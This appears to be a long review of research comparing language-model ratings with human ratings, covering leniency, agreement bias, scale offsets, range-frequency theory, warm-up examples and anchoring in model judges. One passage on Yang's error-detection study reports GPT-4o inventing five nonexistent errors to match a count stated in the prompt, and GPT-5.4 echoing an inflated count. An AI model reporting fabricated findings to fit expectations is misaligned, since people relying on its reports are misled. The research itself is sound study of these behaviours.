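Managers who rate their staff on a five-point scale rarely use the bottom two points. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini does the same. They asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500, from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). About 60% of the executives got a 3, and hardly any got a 1.

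This alone doesn't show that the model was lenient, since nobody knows how many of the executives deserved a 1. Rilke and Sliwka therefore replaced the labels with a target distribution, in which a 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 executives and a 1 the worst fifth, so the average rating should be 3. GPT-5-mini gave an average rating of 3.57 and placed only 0.2% of the executives in the bottom fifth.

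They also had GPT-5-mini write 200-word applications for three entry-level jobs, each at a randomly assigned quality level from 1 to 5. A separate instance of the model, which was not given the level, then rated them. The model rated both executives and applications one at a time and in groups of three or five. The table shows average ratings calculated from Rilke and Sliwka's regressions, using applications of quality 3 as the example.

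| Rated by GPT-5-mini | Singly | In threes | In fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, verbal labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Executives, target distribution | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications of quality 3, verbal labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Applications of quality 3, target distribution | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

Rating several together spread the ratings out in both cases, but it raised the average for executives and lowered it for applications. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever habit was stronger to begin with. The executives' ratings had been bunched in the middle, and those of the applications had been too high. (The next section discusses how other ratings in the same prompt can act as anchors.)

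With the target distribution and groups of five, GPT-5-mini gave about 20% of the applications each rating, as instructed. For the executives, even this combination put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth. Individual ratings could still be wrong when the overall proportions were right. In groups of five, applications' ratings differed from their assigned quality by an average of 0.53 points with the target distribution and 0.51 with the verbal labels. When the model rated applications one at a time, the averages were 0.68 and 0.75, so most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the applications side by side.

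The assigned quality is an imperfect standard, though. GPT-5-mini may have written mediocre applications when told to write bad ones, in which case a rating above 1 would be correct.

Rilke and Sliwka think the model picked up its leniency from its training text, because people tend to write politely about leaders and employees. They did not test this, but another of their experiments shows that the leniency depends on the task. In that experiment, online workers had typed out text from hard-to-read images. GPT-5-mini saw each worker's result on one page out of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers, and had to place the worker in the right fifth of the group. It was not lenient on this task, even when it rated workers one at a time.

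People who rated the same workers from 0 to 100 gave about 10 points more when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus, whereas telling GPT-5-mini about the bonus changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point. Concern for someone's pay may make people generous, but it does not seem to explain the model's leniency.

Language models are often stricter than people when marking essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, from 0 to 1,000. Only Llama 3.3 70B gave higher marks than the human raters, by 30 points on average. The other 11 were stricter, by 23 to 189 points, although all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On four sets of English essays, all 11 models that Sunkavalli could still use were stricter than the trained human raters,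 who differed from each other by only about 1% of the scale.

*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) reports the opposite result, with a language model more lenient than the human raters and an older kind of machine-learning model stricter than both. Even successive versions of one model can differ, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the ENEM essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Calling language models lenient or strict therefore makes little sense without naming the model and the task.

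Sunkavalli also shows how noise in human ratings can make a gap look more uneven than it is. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, as if they used a narrower part of the scale. But an essay that one person overrated is more likely to land in the top fifth, and a second rater will tend to score it lower, an effect called regression to the mean. To allow for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's scores. The narrowing remained clear in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the other. Some of the unevenness in the previous section, such as the error that grew with people's ratings of metaphors, could have the same cause, though averages over many people contain less noise than a single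 score.

### Agreement bias and socially desirable answers

The reversed questionnaire items described earlier let researchers measure agreement bias, a rater's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4.5 on items such as "I am talkative" and 3.5 on items such as "I am quiet". Half the difference between these averages is 0.5, so the model leans half a point towards talkativeness. Half their sum is 4, one point above the midpoint of 3, so the model also leans one point towards agreement.

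Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this calculation for 56 models and 20,993 people who answered the same 300 personality items. They attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to a lean towards one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. Commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus leaned less than most open ones, but more than the average person. The correlations between ordinary and reversed items given earlier match the paper's results.

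Some models leaned towards disagreement, so "agreement bias" is not quite the right name for this. Meyer and colleagues take that as evidence against a popular explanation, that training models to please users makes them agree, because such training should push them all in the same direction. The percentages describe only how models differ from each other. A lean that all 56 models shared equally would add nothing to that variation, even if it put all their ratings well above people's.

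Socially desirable answering is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Reversed items can't separate it from the trait being measured, because someone who wants to seem kind will agree with "I help others" and disagree with "I insult people", just as a kind person would.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. Three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, then rated 289 of the items on six properties, including how desirable it would be to endorse them. Desirability had the strongest link with an item's place on the dimension, with a standardized coefficient of −0.41, compared with 0.23 for whether the item described inner experience, holding the other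 properties constant. Together the six properties explained only 22% of the differences between items, so most of what the dimension represents is still unclear.

The two biases may change in opposite directions as models improve. Meyer and colleagues found that more capable models leaned less towards one end of the scale. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites work by Salecha and colleagues (2024) in which socially desirable answering increased with capability.

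A lean towards one end of the scale could also affect experiments unrelated to personality. Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 how well a story illustrated the function of a mop, and a model that leans towards high numbers would give every story a higher rating. They could have checked for this by also asking how badly the object served as a mop. If both ratings had been high, the lean would have been at least partly responsible for how high they were.

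### Whose rating is requested

A prompt can ask a model for its own answer or for a typical person's answer, and these can be different questions. The distinction hardly arises in experiments with people, because participants answer for themselves and the researcher averages their answers. A typical person's answer is a matter of fact that a researcher can check against survey data, but there is no such fact to check when a prompt asks a model how it felt while reading a word.

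Plisiecki and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt. One gave only the questionnaire's instructions and did not say who was answering. Another asked the model to answer as a "prototypical human" and not as an AI. The third asked it to answer as itself, using functional counterparts of human experiences.

The models disagreed less with each other when they all answered as a typical human. The items on which disagreement fell most included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and appearance. The plain prompt may have left the models answering different questions. Given an item about vivid mental images, one model might answer as a piece of software and another as the person who would normally fill in the form, so their ratings would be far apart even if both used the scale in the same way. The researchers also scored each model on the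 items where disagreement had fallen, giving more weight to larger falls, and these scores correlated at 0.86 with the models' positions on the main dimension. Much of the apparent difference in personality between models may therefore come from whom they answer for.

The study found that models disagreed less with each other, but it did not measure whether they came closer to people. Models could share a stereotype of the typical human and converge on the wrong level. Which people the prompt names also matters. In Siew and colleagues' study of Singapore English, GPT-4o's valence ratings followed people's much less closely when the prompt left out Singapore.

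### Separating judgement from scale use

Some differences between models and people are hard to explain by how they use rating scales. According to *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025), most models place more weight on care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than people do. A model that simply rated everything higher would have higher scores on all five. In a study whose abstract National Affairs reprinted, models were more altruistic than a representative sample of 285 Americans when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more inclined to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas. Because these were decisions, a tendency to give high ratings can't explain the results. A preference for one answer option might, since Meyer and colleagues found such preferences when models chose between options labelled A and B.

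Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separate the two kinds of difference with a statistical model that splits each rating into five terms:

rating = overall mean + word effect + model offset + model-by-word effect + noise

The word effect is how far a word's average rating across all models is above or below that of the average word. The model offset is how far one model's ratings are above or below the other models' ratings, averaged across all words. The model-by-word effect is what remains of a model's rating of a word after accounting for the word effect and the model offset. Noise is the variation between a model's repeated ratings of the same word.

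Suppose one model rates "justice", "gambling" and "spoon" 7, 5 and 3 for their connection to morality, and a second model rates them 6, 4 and 2. Each of the second model's ratings is one point lower, so the offset accounts for the whole difference. If the second model instead answers 5, 5 and 2, its average is still one point lower, but it now gives gambling and justice the same rating. The model-by-word effect is the part of the difference that a constant shift can't account for.

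Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, five times each, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The model-by-word effect, meaning differences between models that vary from word to word, accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance. It was smallest for valence, at 4.8%, and averaged 14.3% for the five senses. It was 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. If the models had differed only in their offsets and in noise, the estimated effect would have been below 0.033% for every quality.

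They show the offset's share for each quality only in a chart, but they single out morality as having a substantial one. Their averages give a rough idea of the offset's size. The word effect accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the model-by-word effect for 16.9%, which leaves 51% for the offset and noise together. If by "dominant" they mean that the word effect was the largest of the four shares, noise accounted for at most 32.1%, so the offset averaged at least about 19%, more than the model-by-word effect.

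The model-by-word effect also includes more than judgement, because the formula has no term for spread. A model that stretches its ratings away from the middle will rate high words too high and low words too low, and the formula counts this as a model-by-word effect. Kriegmair and Wulff have some evidence that stretching doesn't explain the whole effect. They predicted each model's word-by-word deviations on one quality from its deviations on the other 13, and then from other models' deviations. A model's own deviations were on average 1.7 to 3.4 times as informative as other models' deviations. If stretching explained the whole effect, all the models' deviations would follow the same word effects and predict about equally well.

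The offset may reflect more than how the model uses the scale. In the morality prompt, the model rated how far it agreed that it associated the word with morality, rules or anything else that guided its behaviour. A model might score high for most words, producing an offset, because it leans towards agreement or because it does connect more words with rules.

The analysis is also limited because it compares the models only with each other. If all ten rated words as more closely tied to morality than people do, the excess would become part of the overall mean, and if all ten gave the same word a wrong rating, the shared error would become part of the word effect. Such shared errors are a real possibility, since the models' average correlations with human word ratings were only 0.48 to 0.67.

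In Sunkavalli's essay data, which include human scores, the model offset accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the models' scores and the model-by-essay effect for 14.3%. When Sunkavalli estimated each model's offset from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it, the models' typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160. Most of the disagreement with the human scores therefore came from sources other than a constant offset, including errors in the human scores.

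Sachdeva and Boudol compared models with people more directly. They kept each comment's position on the hatefulness scale, and the difficulty of each question, at the values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated how readily each model chose the more hateful answers. All nine models did so more readily than the median person. The result is still ambiguous, because the method assumes that the models found the comments as hateful as people did. A model that found every comment a little more hateful would get the same estimate.

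All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than expected from their answers to the other questions, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. After reading the comments with the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that the models took the questions about severe content more literally than people did and applied the hate speech label more broadly. The format could also have contributed, because the hate speech question had three answer options and the others had five.

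The rating format can't explain the differences between target groups, because the questions and answer options were the same for every group. For comments about Muslims, all nine models chose answers indicating more hate more readily than their general tendency predicted. For comments about gay people, they mostly chose those answers less readily than predicted. The models and the human raters must therefore have treated the comments' content differently, though the ratings don't show which was right.

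## What do warm-up examples do to ratings?

People in rating experiments often practise before rating the real items. Practice explains the task, but it also gives people something to compare the first real item with. Researchers can similarly put worked examples in a language model's prompt. Either kind of warm-up can raise or lower later ratings, so part of a gap between human and model ratings may come from differences in their warm-ups.

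### Practice and discussion among people

In *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances*, Ward and Marco (2024) used an unusually thorough warm-up. Judges listened to pairs of short recordings and rated how similar the two were in feeling, tone and intent, using a slider from 1 ("no similarities") to 5 ("virtually identical"). Only the endpoints had labels, so judges had to decide for themselves what a 2 or a 4 meant.

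Ward and Marco first played the judges three anchor recordings, which illustrated the two extremes and a middle level of similarity. The judges compared their ratings and discussed what had influenced them during the first ten real pairs and occasionally afterwards. Ward and Marco stressed that they did not expect everyone to converge.

The average correlation between two judges was 0.45 in the first session and 0.72 in a second session with new recordings. Ward and Marco attribute the rise largely to experience, though they note that the judge who agreed least with the others did not return for the second session. That probably explains little of the rise, because excluding that judge from the first session raises its average only to 0.49. The new recordings may also have been easier to judge.

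These correlations measure whether the judges' ratings rose and fell together, but the judges still differed in how high they rated. In the first session some judges were much stricter than others, and some used a narrower part of the scale, even though they had all heard the same anchors and joined the same discussions. In the second session the judges tended to use more of the scale. Ward and Marco still advise anyone who uses the data to standardize each judge's ratings before averaging them, so that judges with a wide range don't dominate the average. Because every session included anchors and discussion, we can't tell from this study how far apart the judges would have been without them.

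### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an influential account of how surrounding items affect a rating in 1965. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) describe his range-frequency theory as a compromise between two tendencies. Raters tend to give equal parts of the scale to equal parts of the range of items they have seen. They also tend to use each part of the scale equally often. The theory combines the two as a weighted average:

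J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

R is the item's position in the range, and F is its position in the ranking:

R = (item − lowest item) / (highest item − lowest item)

F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

The rank counts up from the lowest item. J runs from 0 to 1, and on a scale from 1 to 7 the rating is 1 + 6J. The weight w sets how much the range matters compared with the ranking. According to *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, experiments suggest a value of about 0.5.

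Suppose a story has a quality of 50 on an underlying scale from 0 to 100, and different groups of people rate it right after four practice stories. If the practice stories have qualities of 10, 20, 30 and 70, the range is 60 points wide and the new story is 40 points above the lowest, so R is 0.67. The new story ranks fourth from the bottom out of five, so F is 3/4. With w = 0.5, J is about 0.71 and the rating is 5.25.

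| Practice stories | R | F | Rating of the same story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 70 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 30, 70, 80, 90 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 10, 20, 30, 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 10, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

After a mostly poor practice set, the story gets 5.25, and after a mostly good one it gets 2.75. In the last two rows, both groups have seen the same worst and best stories, yet their ratings differ by 1.5 points. Showing everyone the two ends of the scale therefore isn't enough to bring their ratings to the same level.

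The formula also implies that practice items affect the ranking less as people rate more real items, because they become a smaller share of everything those people have seen. They continue to affect the range for as long as they remain the best or worst items. Since both R and F rise with quality, practice can't reverse the order of items that a person rates against the same background, but it can change the gaps between their ratings, because the ranking spreads out the ratings of items that are close in quality.

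There is good evidence that an item's rank affects how people judge it. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* cites substantial research showing this in many kinds of judgement. It also discusses a rival explanation, in which people infer a bell curve from the average and the end points and judge each item by its rank on that curve.

In the threshold model's terms, practice might change the judgement itself as well as the thresholds that turn it into a rating. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that people drew the line between colours differently when blue items became more or less common, as range-frequency theory predicts. The mix of items also changed how similar the colours seemed in a task that involved no categories.

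Language models may not follow Parducci's formula, but the other items in a prompt can affect their ratings too. As the previous section described, GPT-5-mini's average ratings changed when it rated several executives or job applications together.

### What a worked example can teach a model

One of the practice stories that Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 described a three-pronged tool for loosening soil, which was given a rating of 6 as a gardening fork. From this example, a model could learn that the answer should be a single number and that ratings go at least as high as 6. It could also learn how to turn judgements into numbers, with a tool as good as this one getting a 6. Or it could simply become more likely to write "6" whatever comes next.

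If a researcher finds only that examples improved agreement with people, any of these could be the reason, and they have very different implications. For instance, the examples may have taught the model to reply with a number and no unwanted comments, without making it better at judging gardening forks.

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, use examples to mark the ends of a rating scale. Their prompt for rating how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, lists "essentialness", "although" and "hope" as examples of a 1, and "bat", "frangipane" and "blackbird" as examples of a 5. They warn that without such examples, a model has to infer the extremes and may squeeze its ratings between 2 and 4. They add that the only way to find out whether the examples help is to compare the results with human ratings or other information about the words.

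The six example words are all at the two ends of the scale, so they don't show where a 3 begins. Two models could both give "hope" a 1 and "bat" a 5, as the prompt requires, and still differ by a point on "holiday". Musker and Pavlick's practice answers (1, 2, 7, 6, 1, 2 and 7) also included none from the middle of the scale.

Examples can help even without scores. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, needed a model to grade advice in several languages from 1 to 5. To test possible set-ups, they had another model write five answers to each question, one at each quality level, and treated the intended level as the correct score. The grading model agreed better with the intended scores when its prompt included randomly chosen answers without scores, and it agreed best with eight. People learn from practice items in a similar way, by seeing the kind of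 thing they will have to rate. As with Rilke and Sliwka's job applications, though, the intended level is an imperfect standard.

Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, tried to teach the mapping more fully by giving models four example articles, one for each score. The models scored 2,780 articles in medicine and the life sciences on the scale used to assess British universities' research, from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world leading). The researchers considered using only a 1* and a 4* example, but thought this would do little to help the models separate 3* from 4*, the two most common scores.

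Thelwall and Mohammadi found only weak evidence that warm-up examples improved the match between model and expert scores. They measured this match by rank correlation because models tend to give most articles the same score. Rank correlation does not show whether the examples brought the overall level of the models' scores closer to that of the experts' scores.

### One scored example

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested the effect of different kinds of warm-up examples. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a standard test for models that grade other models' answers. Each question comes with four answers, one of which is correct. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and Lail and Markham counted it as right on a question only if it scored the correct answer higher than each of the other three.

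They then added a reference example to the prompt, consisting of a different question, an answer to it and that answer's score. Some runs used a correct answer, some used an incorrect one, and some included an example of each. In another version, the example came from a different category, such as mathematics when the real question was about safety.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one rating | Accuracy with the mean of eight ratings |
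|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With a single rating, the examples raised accuracy by roughly 1 to 2 percentage points. An example from another category helped as much as a correct answer from the same category, so Lail and Markham think the example helped the model use the scale but taught it little about the subject. The margin of error on the 71.7% is 2.1 points either way, so some of the apparent gains could be due to chance.

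The gain disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings of each answer. They argue that both methods reduce random variation in the scores, and that averaging had already removed most of it. Ties may also be part of the reason. With one whole-number rating per answer, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie for the top score, which counted as wrong, and averaging cut this to 4.5%. A warm-up example could break some of the same ties if it made the model's scores more varied.

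A sentence explaining what to look for helped more than any example. In mathematics, for instance, Lail and Markham told the model to check that the reasoning was valid and the final answer correct. Such sentences added 3.0 points with one rating and 2.1 with eight.

Lail and Markham call the scored example "calibration context", but their results can't show whether it brought the overall level of the model's scores closer to that of people's scores. Accuracy on this test depends only on which of four answers scores highest, so it would have been the same if the example had lowered all four scores by two points. The example's score also came from GPT-5.4 rather than a person, so the example could at most make the model more consistent with its usual scoring.

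Other evidence suggests that a prompt can change how high a judge's ratings are without much changing how it ranks the items. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two open models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems with three prompts, including one that used a scale from 0 to 7 and one for judging only whether the solution was correct. The scores were on different scales, but the rank correlations between prompts were all above 0.9 when 64 ratings were averaged per solution.

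### Copying the answer

Researchers have known since GPT-3 that a model may repeat the answers in its examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy on some tasks could vary from near chance to near the best then achieved, depending on the examples and even their order. The model favoured answers that appeared often among the examples or near the end of the prompt, as well as answers common in its training text.

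Their remedy was to replace the real question with an empty one, such as "N/A", and measure the probability the model gave each answer. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 for the empty question, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a real one. Dividing each probability for the real question by its value for the empty question gives 0.86 for "yes" and 1.33 for "no", so the corrected answer is "no". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

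Zhao and colleagues also called this calibration, but it corrects a model's preference for certain answers and does not align the model's scale with anyone else's. On a scale from 1 to 7, it would make all seven numbers equally likely for an empty item, and there is no reason to think people's thresholds would produce that result.

Models newer than GPT-3 can still follow a number in the prompt very closely, at least when the prompt presents it as a fact. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. The prompt stated an exact number of errors, which was two too high in one version and two too low in another. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average with the higher number than with the lower one, a difference of four between the prompts. The counts from two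 Gemini models changed by about 0.2 or less.

GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 too many errors when the prompt gave no number, but when the prompt gave the inflated number, it reported exactly that number for every passage. For one passage, the prompt claimed there were six errors. GPT-4o found one real error and invented five more to match: four spaces before punctuation marks and an unnecessary article.

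When Yang told the models the true number of errors, agreement between their counts and the true counts rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a measure of whether they had found the right errors rose by only 0.04. A model told that there are exactly six errors may just repeat that number. Counting errors is different from rating, but the same thing could happen with ratings. If a researcher's examples happen to have scores near the human average, a model that drifts towards those scores will match the level of people's ratings more closely without judging any item better.

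### Earlier scores shown to a judge

Companies often have a model grade a text, revise it and grade it again, and the earlier score may stay in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what this does. Anchoring is the pull of a number that someone has already seen on their own estimate. (It has nothing to do with anchor items, which line up two raters' scales.)

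Eight models each scored the same 20 texts under three conditions. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and 4 or more meant that the text was acceptable. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. The second prompt added that the text was a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text.

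The prompt with an earlier score lowered the average rating for all eight models compared with the baseline. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model whose result was compatible with no effect. The share of Claude's ratings that crossed the pass mark also fell by 22 percentage points. The effect averaged about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but less than 0.05 for code reviews. An earlier score can therefore change how ratings compare between tasks as well as their overall level.

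For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The size of that score made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 almost always gave a rating that began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This suggests that the model was not simply moving towards the earlier score. Perhaps it treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text.

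On a different task, a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1's rating did rise with the earlier score, by about 0.27 for each extra point. An earlier score of 3.9 therefore led to a rating about 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1.0 did. Telling the model to ignore earlier scores removed this relationship but not the overall drop in ratings, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

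Kapetanovic and colleagues can't say how much of the drop came from the earlier score, because the same prompt also added an attempt number. They also tested no earlier score of 4 or above, so we don't know whether a good score would have raised the ratings. And an earlier score for the same text is more obviously relevant to its rating than a practice score for a different text. These results show that a number elsewhere in the prompt can change how high a judge's ratings are, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary warm-up examples would change them.

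A researcher could settle this by keeping the practice items the same, changing only their scores, and measuring how far the ratings of new items moved. None of the studies above did exactly this. When Lail and Markham changed an example's score, they also changed the example.

### When examples made no difference

In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) gave a model examples scored by the people whose ratings it had to match. Three psychiatrists used only other psychiatrists' notes to rate how ill patients with depression were, from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). GPT-4o then rated the same 77 notes.

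The psychiatrists had a warm-up of their own. They went through a detailed scoring guide together, rated 70 practice notes separately, and met to discuss the ten on which any two of them differed by two points or more. The researchers took GPT-4o's examples from those practice notes. They chose six notes, one for each score from 1 to 6, on which all three psychiatrists had independently agreed. (Nobody had given a 7.)

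The examples made almost no difference. Weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists' average rating was 0.85 without examples and 0.84 with them. This measure falls if one rater scores consistently higher than the other. The psychiatrists' agreement with each other was 0.77 to 0.78. On the 22 notes that all three psychiatrists rated the same, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.88 without examples and 0.90 with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

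Li and colleagues suggest that the prompt already contained the information the model needed. Both versions included instructions based on the psychiatrists' scoring guide, which described what each level of illness looked like, so the examples may have repeated existing guidance on how to assign scores. The psychiatrists also often disagreed with each other, which left little room for improvement.

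The examples changed some ratings, since GPT-4o's scores with and without them had a kappa of 0.89 rather than 1. These changes must have made about as many ratings worse as better. Without examples, the model rated 22 of the 77 notes as more severe than the psychiatrists did and nine as less severe. The researchers do not report the same breakdown with examples, so a small change in this tendency toward higher ratings could have gone unnoticed.

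### Training for people but not for models

Comparing a model with people can be unfair if only the people practised. Lampinen gives an example in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures* (2024). Earlier research had found that language models were worse than people at sentences such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts…", where the verb has to agree with "boy" although the nouns on either side are plural. But the people had completed 40 training trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had seen no instructions or examples.

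Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind that is now obsolete, by asking which form of the verb it considered more likely. In the hardest condition it chose the wrong form 92% of the time. With two correct sentences in front of the question, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable", its error rate fell to 19%, and with eight sentences to 16%. In that condition it now made fewer errors than the trained people did. (The comparison is still not exact, because the people read Italian and had to spot mistakes, while the model completed English sentences.)

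The examples can't have taught Chinchilla much grammar, because even eight sentences with no nesting brought its error rate well below the human one. Lampinen concludes that the examples mainly set the context. Internet text includes plenty of careless writing, so a prompt without examples gives a model trained on it little sign that careful grammar is called for. People in a laboratory already know that the researcher wants a correct answer.

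People may have needed the practice too. Lampinen reanalyzed the original data and found that, even after training, participants did not seem to do better than chance the first time they saw the hardest kind of sentence. This result is based on only 55 people.

Lampinen recommends giving models examples whenever people received them, without giving away the answers. None of Lampinen's examples came from the hardest condition, and they shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences. Lampinen also tried several sets of examples and balanced singular and plural nouns. When random mixing disrupted this balance, the model made more mistakes.

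This advice is harder to follow for ratings. A practice question about grammar has one right answer, but a practice question about a gardening fork doesn't, so whoever fills in a rating of 6 is deciding how good a fork has to be to get one. Leaving the examples out puts the model at a disadvantage compared with people who practised, but including them gives it the standards of whoever filled in the ratings, so the choice of that person matters.

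The standards came from the model itself in Lail and Markham's experiment and from the researchers in Musker and Pavlick's. Human participants who discuss their practice ratings develop shared standards, and another group might settle on different ones. A model shown the practice items without the group's ratings has no direct way to learn that group's standards. It may reply in the right format, use the whole scale and put the items in a sensible order, but still rate everything a point higher than the people it is supposed to match.

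## Is a matching pattern weaker evidence than matching levels?

A matching pattern is usually weaker evidence than matching levels when a study has only a few conditions. A model can rank four stories in the same order as people by luck or by following a very simple rule, and neither is likely to reproduce the human means as well. But researchers can also shift a model's ratings to the human level without changing how it judges anything. A pattern that still matches after someone rewrites the items is better evidence of similarity than a level that matches once.

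### Rain in April

Much of the argument for taking levels more seriously goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who complained that theories in psychology rarely faced a test they could fail. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, imagines a theory of the weather. If it correctly predicts that some rain will fall next April, nobody will be much impressed. Correctly predicting that April will be wetter than May is hardly better. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days of the month, people may still put this down to luck. They will be more interested if it names the seven days, and more again if it gives the inches of rain for each one. Meehl took from the philosopher Karl Popper the principle that passing a test supports a theory to the extent that the theory could easily have failed it.

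Matching a pattern is like correctly predicting that April will be wetter than May, while matching levels is like correctly predicting the inches of rain. Meehl's earlier paper, *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), explains why collecting more data doesn't make a prediction about direction riskier. Physical theories usually predict numbers, so more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass. Most psychological theories predict only which of two means will be higher. With enough data, almost any two means differ significantly, so even a worthless theory has nearly an even chance of success. Language models are an extreme case, as GPT-4's very small p-values showed.

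### Four stories in 24 orders

In Musker and Pavlick's second experiment, GPT-4's ratings showed all five of the differences found in people's ratings. The five comparisons use the same four means, so some results follow from others. For example, if the baseline is rated above the story with a compromised history, and that story is rated above the one with both flaws, the baseline must also be rated above the one with both flaws. Matching all five by chance is therefore more likely than the 1 in 32 expected from five independent coin tosses.

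Counting the possible orders is a better method. Four means can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The five differences require the baseline to come first and the story with both flaws to come last, but the other two stories can come in either order. So 2 of the 24 orders, or 1 in 12, pass the test.

Suppose GPT-4 had also come within half a point of the human mean for each story. That range is one point wide on a scale that spans six points, so a mean equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale would land in it 1 time in 6. Four independent means would all do so 1 time in 6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. By this estimate, matching the levels by luck is about a hundred times less likely than matching the pattern.

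That figure rests on generous assumptions, though. A sensible rater's means would fall in a narrower range, because in all four stories the object has the right structure and John uses it correctly. If we assume only that the means lie between 4 and 7, the chance rises to 1 in 3 for each story and 1 in 81 for all four. The means are also not independent, because the stories differ by only a detail or two, and a rater who comes close on one will probably come close on the others. If all four means moved together, only one number would have to be right, and the chance would be about 1 in 6. The half-point margin is also arbitrary.

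Besides luck, the simple rule "the more damage, the lower the rating" could explain the matches. The baseline has no flaws, two of the stories have one each and the last has two, so the rule predicts all five differences. A short program could follow it by searching for phrases such as "by accident", with no information about what a mop is. But the rule doesn't predict the levels, because it doesn't specify a starting rating or how many points to subtract for each flaw. GPT-4's five matches are therefore evidence against random ordering, but they don't favour humanlike judgement over counting flaws.

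The pattern in the first experiment was harder to match because each compromised story had exactly one flaw, so a rater who only counted flaws would have rated them all the same. The theory predicts the direction of six comparisons between types of flaw, and GPT-4's ratings matched all six. Random guessing would do that 1 time in 64 if the comparisons were independent, which is a generous assumption here too, since the three questions concern the same stories. GPT-3's ratings matched only three of the six, although they also showed all five differences in the second experiment.

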